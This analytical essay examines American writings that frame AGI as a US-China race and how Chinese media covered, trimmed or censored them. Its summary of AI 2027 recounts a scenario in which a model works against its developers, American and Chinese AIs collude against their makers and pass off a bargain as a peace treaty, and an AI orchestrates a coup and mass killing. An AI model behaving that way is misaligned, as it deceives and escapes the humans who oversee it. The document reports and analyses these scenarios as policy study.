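# How Chinese analysts read American writing about an AGI race, and whether that writing helps cause one

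## The American writings and what they say about China

Since 2024, American researchers, company executives and government advisers have published essays, scenarios and recommendations that treat the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a race between the United States and China. According to most of them, whoever gets there first could gain a permanent advantage. Chinese journalists, scholars and officials have read some of these writings and drawn conclusions about American aims. Critics of the race narrative worry that it could fulfil itself by convincing Beijing that it has to reach AGI first, even if it did not set out to. Five texts published between June 2024 and January 2026 contain the main versions of the American argument.

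### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. The usual Chinese term for it, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who promotes it may have only a versatile chatbot in mind. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field.

The link between the two is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research faster. Writers call a very fast version of this an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) measure this acceleration with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI assistants improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without them. In their scenario, the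 leading American company reaches a multiplier of 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September, when a year of algorithmic progress takes a week. Overall progress speeds up less, because they attribute only about half of it to algorithms and the rest to computing power, which grows at its ordinary pace.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Some writers think a short lead could become one because of the multiplier. In August 2027 of the same scenario, American AI speeds up research 25-fold and Chinese AI tenfold, so China is only two months behind but falls behind faster each month. The race narrative relies heavily on this inference, which is open to dispute. If self-improvement stalls because chips are scarce or experiments take time, the lead stays at two months. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought it plausible that the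 climb during 2027 could go up to five times slower or faster than they described.

### The case for a decisive American lead

The earliest of the five texts is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner posted in June 2024. He had worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control superhuman AI, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), counted 165 pages and warned that he relied on a good deal of speculation. The essay is both a forecast and a call to action, and its argument about China is mostly in one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024).

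Aschenbrenner begins with military power. A country can fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up for it elsewhere, but he writes that with superintelligence, "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology beat Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a hundred hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He expects superintelligent researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would matter as much as the coalition's advantage did. He thinks months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. He also thinks the leader could probably disarm a nuclear rival by locating its submarines and mobile launchers and intercepting whatever it managed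 to fire.

He described what the Chinese Communist Party could do "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", not a Chinese AGI effort already under way in 2024. He thought China would then have a clear path, which was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms." Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he thought good enough for AI, and Huawei's best AI chip gave perhaps two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's equivalent. Electricity worried him more. The largest future data centres might need 100 gigawatts, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the whole United States has. He expected American laboratories to stay well ahead on algorithms unless China stole their methods, which he considered trivially easy at the time. Their lead would be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. He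 admitted that he did not know the party's intentions, but he wanted the United States to plan for an all-out Chinese effort.

His recommendations to Washington follow from that assumption. The most urgent is to secure the laboratories, which, he wrote in his overview of *Situational Awareness*, were handing their key secrets to the CCP "on a silver platter". He also wants the big computing clusters on American soil and the companies working with the military and the intelligence agencies. He wants a long lead partly for safety, because a two-year lead would let the United States pause for six months at a dangerous moment to check that its systems were under control, while a two-month lead would not. He would offer China a deal when the United States is clearly going to win. He considers a treaty before then fanciful, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. Under the deal,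 China would accept rules against proliferation in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

A Chinese reader who accepts Aschenbrenner's premises would expect negotiation to start after China has lost. That gives China a reason to hurry, or to wreck the American effort before it succeeds. Aschenbrenner sees the danger of sabotage, and presents the offer partly as a way to head off a last-ditch attack.

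Five months later, on 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress its *2024 Report to Congress*, which endorsed racing outright. Congress created the commission, which is purely advisory, in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members voted for the report and its 32 recommendations. The first asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability." The Manhattan Project was the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

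The commissioners attached two specific measures to their proposed crash programme. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with funding to match. The secretary of defense would assign a "DX Rating" to items the AI industry needs, which under American defence procurement rules puts an order ahead of all lower-rated ones. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A system that only equals people would satisfy the first half of this definition, but the second half describes one that beats the best person at everything, which is closer to what other writers call superintelligence. The programme's goal therefore depends on which half one reads.

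The recommendation contains nothing about China's own pursuit of AGI. The report's introduction accuses Beijing of seeking global dominance in several industries, including AI, through subsidies and self-sufficiency, but that is a charge about industrial policy. The evidence that China was racing to AGI in particular was thin. The fourth recommendation on the same list called for a task force to find ways to limit China's access to, and development of, advanced technologies that threaten American security. A Chinese reader therefore saw the proposal to race and the proposal to hold China back within a single page.

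Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also wants democracies to stay ahead, and he puts more weight than the commission did on denying China chips. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be one or two years away, but says it might take considerably longer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

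Amodei presents China as one of several actors who might misuse powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the central passage, where he ranks China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and considers it the country most likely to overtake the United States. He adds that its government is autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state. He fears what that government could do with powerful AI, first at home and then abroad, whether or not it has adopted AGI as a goal. He also lists AI companies among the dangers, with some embarrassment because he runs one. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes* summarised his requests as controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and transparency rules for developers. The export controls date from 2022 and restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei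 calls chips and the tools to make them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, and suggests that blocking their sale to China may be the most important thing the United States can do. Later in 2026 he also began to call for slowing frontier AI development.

### Two accounts of how a race could go wrong

The other two texts give more space to what a race would do to the countries in it. One is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for deterrence published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a state watching a rival try to build superintelligence. The rival could lose control of its system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain a "strategic monopoly", the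 paper's term for an advantage that overturns the nuclear balance and leaves other states at its mercy. Either way, the watching state has a reason to stop the project early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that it also has the means, because they consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage, through cyberattacks that degrade a training run or, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres.

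"Superintelligence Strategy" concludes that no great power can safely make an open bid for dominance. It calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that the leading AI powers are already in it. To keep it stable, the paper proposes that governments tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular steps, place data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres. The strategy also calls for nonproliferation and competitiveness. For nonproliferation, states would track AI chips, much as they have tracked uranium, to keep them from terrorists and pariah states. For competitiveness, the United States would bring AI into its armed forces and make more advanced chips at home, because a crisis over Taiwan could cut off supply.

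This logic runs against the commission's recommendation, since an American Manhattan Project for AGI is the kind of bid that would invite sabotage. It also treats China differently. The argument needs only the assumption that China, like any state, wants to survive, and no claim about Chinese ideology or a Chinese crash programme. But one of the paper's historical precedents is that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The paper also takes a side, in favour of keeping "the broader Western world" at the forefront.

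It is doubtful that such deterrence would hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a scholarly critique of the race, treats it as promising because mutual threats would slow both sides down, but also raises serious problems. Threats of sabotage can escalate into war, and deterrence would more plausibly delay AI progress than halt it. If companies secured their projects against hacking, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. A Chinese planner faces a further difficulty because MAIM rewards whichever side has the better spies and the better-protected data centres, so a government could accept the whole theory and still build faster.

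*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the policy advocate Thomas Larsen and the student Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their draft for a general audience. The forecast draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The authors say that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for predictive accuracy. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

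The plot centres on two invented companies, OpenBrain, the leading American developer, and DeepCent, its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind and short of chips because of export controls and a lack of state support, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. Under the heading "China Wakes Up", the General Secretary, who has long preferred factories to software companies, gives in to party hawks who warn that he can no longer ignore the race. He begins to nationalise AI research and to merge the best researchers into a collective under DeepCent. China builds a new mega-datacentre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where over 80 percent of new chips will go. Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. In his shorter summary in *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander (2025) put China's awakening in early 2027, at about the same time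 as Washington's.

The fictional General Secretary responds to American progress and export controls. The hawks point to the growing race, and the shortage of chips makes the problem worse. Nobody in Beijing cites an American essay in the story.

In February 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's model. Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained system, and anyone who has them can run it. The American president responds with cyberattacks, which achieve little, and both sides move military forces around Taiwan. By August, OpenBrain alone has twice China's computing power, and American companies together have seven times China's. China's overtures about arms control fail. In the autumn OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives must vote on whether to keep using it, with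 DeepCent two months behind, and the story splits according to the result.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. A desperate China offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the American side sees no reason to stop while it is winning. Both countries hand more and more of their military and industry to AI systems that neither country controls. The American and Chinese systems strike a bargain at their makers' expense and present it to the humans as a peace treaty. In 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

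In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain shuts down the suspect model and rebuilds on a design whose reasoning people can read, while the president uses emergency powers to give the company half the world's AI computing power. The American and Chinese governments fail to agree on a pause, and the president then picks a strategy labelled "We win, they lose". The two countries' AI systems negotiate a deal in July 2028, but the Chinese system has secretly betrayed its own government. Around 2030 the AIs orchestrate a bloodless coup in China, elections follow, and a world government forms under United Nations branding and "obvious U.S. control".

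So even the more hopeful of the two endings removes the Communist Party from power. The authors say they are not proposing it as a plan and do not endorse many of the actions in either branch, but a reader in Beijing has no particular reason to give that disclaimer more weight than the plot. The team published its actual advice later, in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). In that scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the underlying recommendation as a "verified slowdown" between the two countries and quoted Larsen as hoping to stretch the transition over perhaps a decade.

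### The five compared

| Text | Kind | What China is doing or will do | What Washington should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 (Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*) | Forecast and call to action | Will mount an all-out effort once it wakes up to AGI; can outbuild the US and steal its algorithms | Secure the labs, build clusters at home, keep a lead of about two years, offer a deal once victory is clear |
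| First recommendation, November 2024 (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission) | Official advice to Congress | Seeks dominance in AI and other industries; no specific claim about AGI | Fund a Manhattan Project-like programme to race to AGI |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, March 2025 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Deterrence proposal | Will act like any threatened state and may sabotage a bid for dominance | Deter such bids, keep chips from rogue actors, make chips at home |
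| *AI 2027*, April 2025 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Forecast as a scenario | Wakes up in mid-2026, centralises research, steals a leading model, later seeks a pause | No recommendation in the text; a verified slowdown in the team's 2026 work |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 (Amodei) | Essay on risks, with policy advice | Ranks second in AI and is likeliest to overtake the US; could use AI for repression and conquest | Block chip sales to China, require transparency, fund safety research |

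The third column contains very little about a Chinese AGI programme that existed at the time of writing. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* place such a programme in the future. Hendrycks and his co-authors infer China's behaviour from the position any rival state would be in, and Amodei reasons from China's capabilities and form of government. This may be sound planning, since a government that waits for proof of a rival's programme may wait too long. But it also means the texts could have been wrong about China when they appeared and become right afterwards.

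### The language of winning in official policy

The Trump administration adopted the language of an AI race more readily than the theory behind it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. When President Trump presented the plan, he said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. In the plan, however, winning meant having the largest AI ecosystem, because the country that had it would set the world's technical standards and gain the economic and military benefits. The plan called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power plants, exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of chip controls, but it did not adopt the commission's crash programme for AGI.

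The Manhattan Project came up again in November 2025, when Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to apply AI to scientific research. The order compared the programme to the wartime project in urgency and ambition, but it dealt with science and energy and set no goal of reaching AGI first. Anyone who read only the headlines, in Washington or Beijing, could easily have missed this distinction.

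Some officials did know the longer argument. Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Asked in a May 2025 interview whether the United States might ever pause, he wondered what would happen if it paused and China carried on. That December, a Senate committee heard a fuller version from Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official who by then handled national security policy at Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) said Chinese companies were extracting trade secrets from American ones to make up for a shortage of computing power. He described the rivalry as two contests, one to build the best models and one to spread American or Chinese AI through the rest of the world.

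The second contest can justify policies that the first would rule out. In January 2026 the administration was easing the ban on advanced chip sales to China and letting Nvidia sell its H200 processors there. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* reports that Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." For someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage within a few years, the comparison is only a little exaggerated. Supporters of the sales, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also said they wanted America to win, but they were thinking about market share. They argued that every American chip sold in China was a sale that Huawei did not make.

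The disagreement continued through the spring. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* credited many in Congress and the administration with championing export controls and acting against distillation attacks, in which a company trains its own model on a rival's outputs. It also warned that looser restrictions could leave the CCP close to the frontier by 2028, in the neck-and-neck race Anthropic hoped to avoid.

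## How the writings reached Chinese readers, and what was left out

*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), published a month before Aschenbrenner posted *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, reported that whenever someone like Sam Altman of OpenAI or the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an interview, several Chinese outlets quickly translated and analysed it. Chinese media covered the American essays on AGI in the same way. Summaries of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay appeared within about a day. They described the technology in detail but often didn't mention China.

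### The channels

Much of the early coverage appeared on WeChat, a messaging app where anyone can publish articles through a public account. Two accounts devoted to AI, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), have millions of followers each, and mainstream sites regularly republish their articles. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, ranked these accounts among the best sources he collected. AI Era's summary of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* compared the coming power of AGI to a sword of Damocles and called him "gentle and elegant". In the essay itself, as quoted by Quartz, Amodei wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the CCP.

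Finance sites were nearly as important. Sina Finance, Xueqiu, 21st Century Business Herald and Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) covered all four of the essays that Duff studied. *Situational Awareness* got a second wave of Chinese attention about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well. General news portals also run long American essays in full. NetEase's *AI正在创造更聪明的AI* ("AI is creating smarter AI") set the English text of a viral essay by the American entrepreneur Matt Shumer beside a Chinese translation and advised readers to save it for later. Some investors publish replies. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist and former economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, answered an American scenario of economic upheaval with *THE 2028 CHINESE INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, in which he argued that China had so little standardised business software that AI would have little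 to replace.

Readers argue about the essays on Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer site where threads on Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. Smaller discussions took place on the video site Bilibili, the microblogging site Weibo and personal blogs.

People who work in AI can skip all of this and read the originals. In *Topology of "China AI"*, the writer Afra interviews an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, identified only as H. He starts the day on X and reads LessWrong, the American forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He deleted Zhihu after ChatGPT came out because he found only recycled content there. H studied in California, so he may be unusually well connected, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of three leading researchers' views, describes many younger Chinese researchers as similarly connected.

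Universities and state-backed institutes also follow the American debate. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. But state institutions said little publicly about the four essays. Duff found that a state-backed think tank had discussed *Superintelligence Strategy* and that The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned news site, had covered *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay. He found no other state-linked coverage.

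### What each channel can reveal about Beijing

The best guide to what the Party's leaders think is their own documents and speeches, which are usually general. In 2018 Xi Jinping said that China must make AI safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, treats the remark as a set of goals whose details Xi left to others. Ministry documents are the next best guide. They state government policy, but the ministries compete with one another, and one ministry's proposals may be dropped.

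Party newspapers and journals rank just below official documents. The Party uses them to announce priorities and explain policies, so Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, counts how often a term appears in them as a rough measure of the Party's interest. This would have worked in one case he describes. In December 2016, the founder of ByteDance told a business magazine that his news app needed no editor-in-chief. Within weeks, *People's Daily* ran an editorial arguing that an age of algorithms needs editors-in-chief even more. In September 2017, its website ran attacks on recommendation algorithms three days in a row. The following April, regulators had app stores block the app for three weeks, and binding rules on such algorithms followed in 2021. A similar series on AGI in *People's Daily*, or in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, would deserve the same attention,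 but an article on a state-owned commercial site such as The Paper would not. The Paper operates within state limits but presents itself as livelier than the traditional Party press, and its article on *AI 2027* came from a WeChat account.

Statements by advisers and heads of state-backed institutes are harder to interpret. These people avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some repeat messages on instruction, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that their warnings about AI are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, because most are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and not promoted abroad. It also says that some experts may speak up partly to join a global class of farsighted technologists. An older and more sceptical post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, warned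 that Chinese scientists know which phrases get a paper published in the West. An adviser's statement is therefore fair evidence of what people close to the leadership can say, but weaker evidence of what the leaders believe.

Laboratory staff are good sources on what engineers think, especially when they speak anonymously. Their companies' public statements are less useful. H said that DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, needs approval from the city's propaganda officials for its external communications. WeChat accounts and finance sites mainly show what editors consider interesting and safe to print, and Zhihu shows the opinions of people who choose to post there.

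This order applies to speakers more than to platforms, so a reader who dismisses everything on WeChat will miss some senior people. In March 2024 The Intellectual, a science outlet on WeChat, hosted a discussion of AGI, open models and safety spending. Bit Wise reported that the panel included a founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, ByteDance's head of research, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor and counsellor to China's cabinet.

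### From foreign debate to Chinese regulation

Bloggers and journalists may affect Beijing's views even if their writing is weak evidence of those views. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced the wording of finished Chinese regulations back to its sources. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events in the world create a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks then argue about solutions in what he calls the "world of ideas", and the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into rules. An idea can move back and forth between the layers several times.

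Foreign debates enter mainly through the world of ideas, as they did with China's rules on deepfakes. State media first mentioned deepfakes in August 2018, when *Science and Technology Daily* reported on a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to detect them. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 television series, and the result went viral. Almost all early state media articles on deepfakes cited American research, and one newspaper covering the scandal drew on a Carnegie video about how countries should tackle them. Two months after the clip appeared, a legislative subcommittee proposed an amendment to the civil code against faking a person's likeness. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, set technical bodies and companies to work on the problem, and the technology company Tencent persuaded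 people to use the milder term "deep synthesis". Full regulations followed in November 2022.

Chinese journalism can have the same effect without foreign help. In 2020 a magazine article drew on the work of Chinese sociologists to describe how delivery algorithms endangered food couriers. It caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rules on recommendation algorithms included protections for workers.

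Duff suggests that the American essays could spread by the route Sheehan describes, with writers at AI Era and Synced alerting officials and engineers to the possibility that AGI is near and hard to control. This is plausible, but he has no example of a rule or decision that one of the four essays influenced. In Sheehan's cases the pressure to act came from a Chinese scandal, and American research provided concepts and options. The cases also concern online content and working conditions, where officials tolerated a lively debate. Sheehan found less room for debate on more politically sensitive subjects, and almost none on Taiwan. Xi had not micromanaged AI regulation as of 2023, but he can dictate policy on matters he takes up himself. A warning that AI might escape human control could well pass through the funnel. A claim that the United States seeks permanent dominance raises a question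 of national security, and fewer people would probably be involved in deciding how to answer it, leaving fewer public traces.

### Nine items on *AI 2027*

The first close study of Chinese coverage, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, appeared on LessWrong in April 2025. LessWrong users jeanne_ and eeeee searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, with help from an AI research tool. They concentrated on 4 to 7 April, the first days after the report's release, and examined nine items in detail. Five kept at least part of the report's account of the rivalry between the United States and China.

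| Item | Views, where known | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|
| AI Era article on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | – | None in the timeline |
| Question thread on Zhihu | 155,480 | Long and often angry discussion |
| Walkthrough video on Bilibili | 105 | Most of the early plot; nothing on protests against the Chinese government |
| Subtitled interview excerpt on Bilibili | 844 | None; the excerpt ends before the part on China |
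| Post by "AI Fish PhD" on Weibo | – | Brief mention of the race |
| Liu Wei's personal blog | – | Extensive, under a nickname for China |
| "A Science Fiction Article" on Juejin, a site for programmers | 24 | Extensive, including Taiwan |
| Liu Pangpang's post on Tencent News | – | One joke; no rivalry |
| Post on the blog Yumiok | – | None |

The AI Era article matters most because of its reach. Its headline described a doomsday timeline in which superintelligence takes over the world in 2027 and people become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. The timeline had eight entries, beginning with the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 and ending in December 2027 with the AI consolidating its power and people having only months left to control their future. It left out every Chinese element of the plot, including the awakening in Beijing and the theft of the American model. The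 article closed with critics who considered the forecast unscientific or unrealistic.

Cutting China from the story changes its meaning. Without DeepCent close behind OpenBrain, the disaster looks like a purely technical failure, and readers can't tell that "AI 2027" attributes it partly to competition between governments.

Several articles said the report was 76 pages long, although it has 71, and picked out the same milestones. The study concluded that the writers were copying from one another. So fewer people read the original and decided for themselves what to leave out than the number of articles suggests. A single cut at AI Era removed China from the version that appeared on two mainstream sites.

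Some writers found ways to keep China in their accounts. Liu Wei called the country "East Big" (东大) and described the stolen model, the centralised research programme and the Chinese AI that betrays its makers. He uses WordPress, which is hard to run in China, so he may live abroad. The author on Juejin presented the scenario as science fiction and covered nearly all of it. On Tencent News, Liu Pangpang kept one line of the timeline, "China fully awakens", and asked with a smile whether China hadn't already done so ahead of schedule.

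The interview excerpt is weaker evidence of editing than the study suggests. The uploader posted only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation with Kokotajlo and Alexander, which left out the sections on the race with China and on misalignment. But everything after that point is missing, including a harmless section on whether superintelligence could transform science, so the uploader may simply have stopped early.

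Nine items from a few days are too small a sample for meaningful percentages, and most had tiny audiences. The only complete Chinese translation found, which credited Google's Gemini 2.5, had 105 views.

### The Zhihu thread

The discussion on Zhihu is the best record of how Chinese readers responded to *AI 2027* with its material on China left in. It opened on 4 April with a request for opinions on the forecast and attracted more than 36 answers. Many contributors seem to have read the English original, and some also referred to Aschenbrenner and Amodei.

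One contributor, Hu Yiming, saw the forecast as part of what he called an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI. He accepted that progress could be rapid but questioned the forecast's assumptions about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He also objected to its hostility towards China, especially on semiconductors. Zhang Shengwu thought political instability and human behaviour could disrupt the timetable. Two others called the forecast half science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. Another took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had held up well.

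The most common complaint was bias. One reader asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by this reader's count, 28 percent of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. A few readers wanted Beijing to take Taiwan or to be tougher on the United States. A commenter on the LessWrong study thought the repeated references to stolen weights had put Chinese readers off, because after DeepSeek many were proud of what their own companies could invent.

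The calls for toughness are limited evidence that the race narrative can harden opinion in China. They come from a handful of people on a site with a nationalist reputation, and nothing connects those people to anyone in government. Afra describes a faction on the site that treats manufacturing strength and technological self-sufficiency as the answer to everything, and such readers may have held these views before they heard of *AI 2027*.

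### Sixty-one sources on four essays

Duff's study covers more texts and a longer period. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who was last posted to Hong Kong, did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He gathered 61 mainland Chinese sources on *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and published his results in May 2026.

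He found six articles on *Superintelligence Strategy*, 13 on *Situational Awareness*, and more than 20 each on *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. He estimated total readership at over a million each for *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands each for the other two. These figures are much larger than those in the LessWrong study, which was done in the first days of the coverage and has no readership numbers for AI Era or Sina Finance. Views also exceed readers, since one person may open several articles. Even so, a million readers is a substantial audience for long essays about the future of AI, though a tiny part of the Chinese public.

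Of the 61 sources, 85 percent were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay they described, and about nine did take one. Duff describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic engagement, but neutrality alone does not show that. A writer can summarise a forecast faithfully because it attracts clicks. It is also easier to stay neutral about an essay after removing the passages that accuse one's own government.

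Only 43 percent of the sources, or about 26, mentioned competition between the United States and China, nearly all of them in passing. The share was 60 percent for articles on *AI 2027* and 18 percent for articles on Amodei's essay. If those two works drew about the same number of articles, roughly half of the articles on the other two mentioned the competition. The *AI 2027* figure is close to the earlier study's five items out of nine, but the two samples overlap, so neither result independently confirms the other.

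Chinese editors may have found Amodei more dangerous to print than Kokotajlo, since he attacks the CCP by name, but the gap between 60 and 18 percent could also come from how the essays are structured. *AI 2027* is hard to retell without DeepCent, whereas Amodei presents China as one danger among several, so a short summary can leave China out for lack of space.

Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the CCP as a threat. It kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Another outlet, GenAI (硅星GenAI), wrote about "misuse for seizing power" without saying by whom.

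Both samples include only what was still online at the time of the search. They omit posts that censors had deleted, private WeChat groups and internal government reports. Neither study covered the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's call for a Manhattan Project, the only one of the five texts with official standing, so both measure only the reception of private American writing.

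### Who made the cuts

There are three main explanations for the omissions. Writers may have censored themselves, editors may have thought their readers did not care about geopolitics, or someone in the state may have told them what to remove.

An order from above is the least likely explanation for the omissions in most cases. The originals appear to be freely accessible in mainland China. Some outlets discussed the rivalry, and those that softened or avoided it did so in different ways. AI Era cut China from its timeline, while the headhunting firm replaced the name of the CCP. An order would probably have produced more uniform results. An order is harder to rule out for the AI Era article, because Sina Finance and The Paper, which also ran it, are large outlets under supervision. The LessWrong post lists a cautious writer, an editor, a publisher's guidelines and a higher authority as possible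 sources of the cut, and warns against reading too much into one case. Since the article appeared first on WeChat, a decision made there would explain all three versions.

Readers' tastes probably explain part of the silence. Duff thinks that readers of technology news want to know what AI will soon be able to do, which would help explain why *Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay about deterrence, got only six articles. The Chinese public also views AI favourably. In Stanford's 2026 AI Index, cited by Asterisk, more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. But the Zhihu thread shows that these readers did not mind geopolitics when they came across it. Their tastes also cannot explain why a publisher would translate almost all of a very long essay and leave out one paragraph.

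Self-censorship is the best explanation for the removal of that paragraph. Anyone who publishes an attack on the CCP in China risks losing an account or worse, so a careful editor would cut it without being told. The state is still responsible in a sense, since editors learned their caution from it. But they are cautious about any criticism of the Party, and would cut an accusation that it is building a totalitarian nightmare even from an essay about agriculture. The cut is therefore very little evidence of official views on AGI.

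### Censorship as a signal

The LessWrong authors nevertheless proposed to watch Chinese censorship for signs that Beijing had started to take an AGI race seriously. The *AI 2027* website was open to readers in China in April 2025, even though one of its endings describes a coup against the Party. If the leadership came to regard AGI as a matter of national security, they expected three changes:

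1. Censors would block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, particularly those that show China in competition with other countries.
2. The authorities would control domestic discussion of AI more tightly, and permissible accounts of it would become more alike.
3. Officially approved messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions would appear.

If none of this happened, that might suggest that competition over AGI was not yet a priority.

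The first change had not happened by May 2026, when Duff found all four essays still accessible in China. That may be weak evidence of the leadership's intentions. A commenter on the LessWrong study pointed out that China's firewall blocks sites on a list, and that even popular new sites can take months to be added. *AI 2027* may be too obscure for censors to bother with. The study also noted that censors give priority to material that could bring people out to protest, and a forecast in English is unlikely to do that.

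There is some evidence for tighter control at home, but it points to a different motive, the ordinary aim of preventing unrest, which requires no view about AGI. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. The government had just announced a plan for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027, and officials may have wanted to quiet people who could make the technology unpopular. Meanwhile, AI Era could tell its readers that they had months left to control their future, a prophecy that does not bring angry people together the way crashes and lost jobs can.

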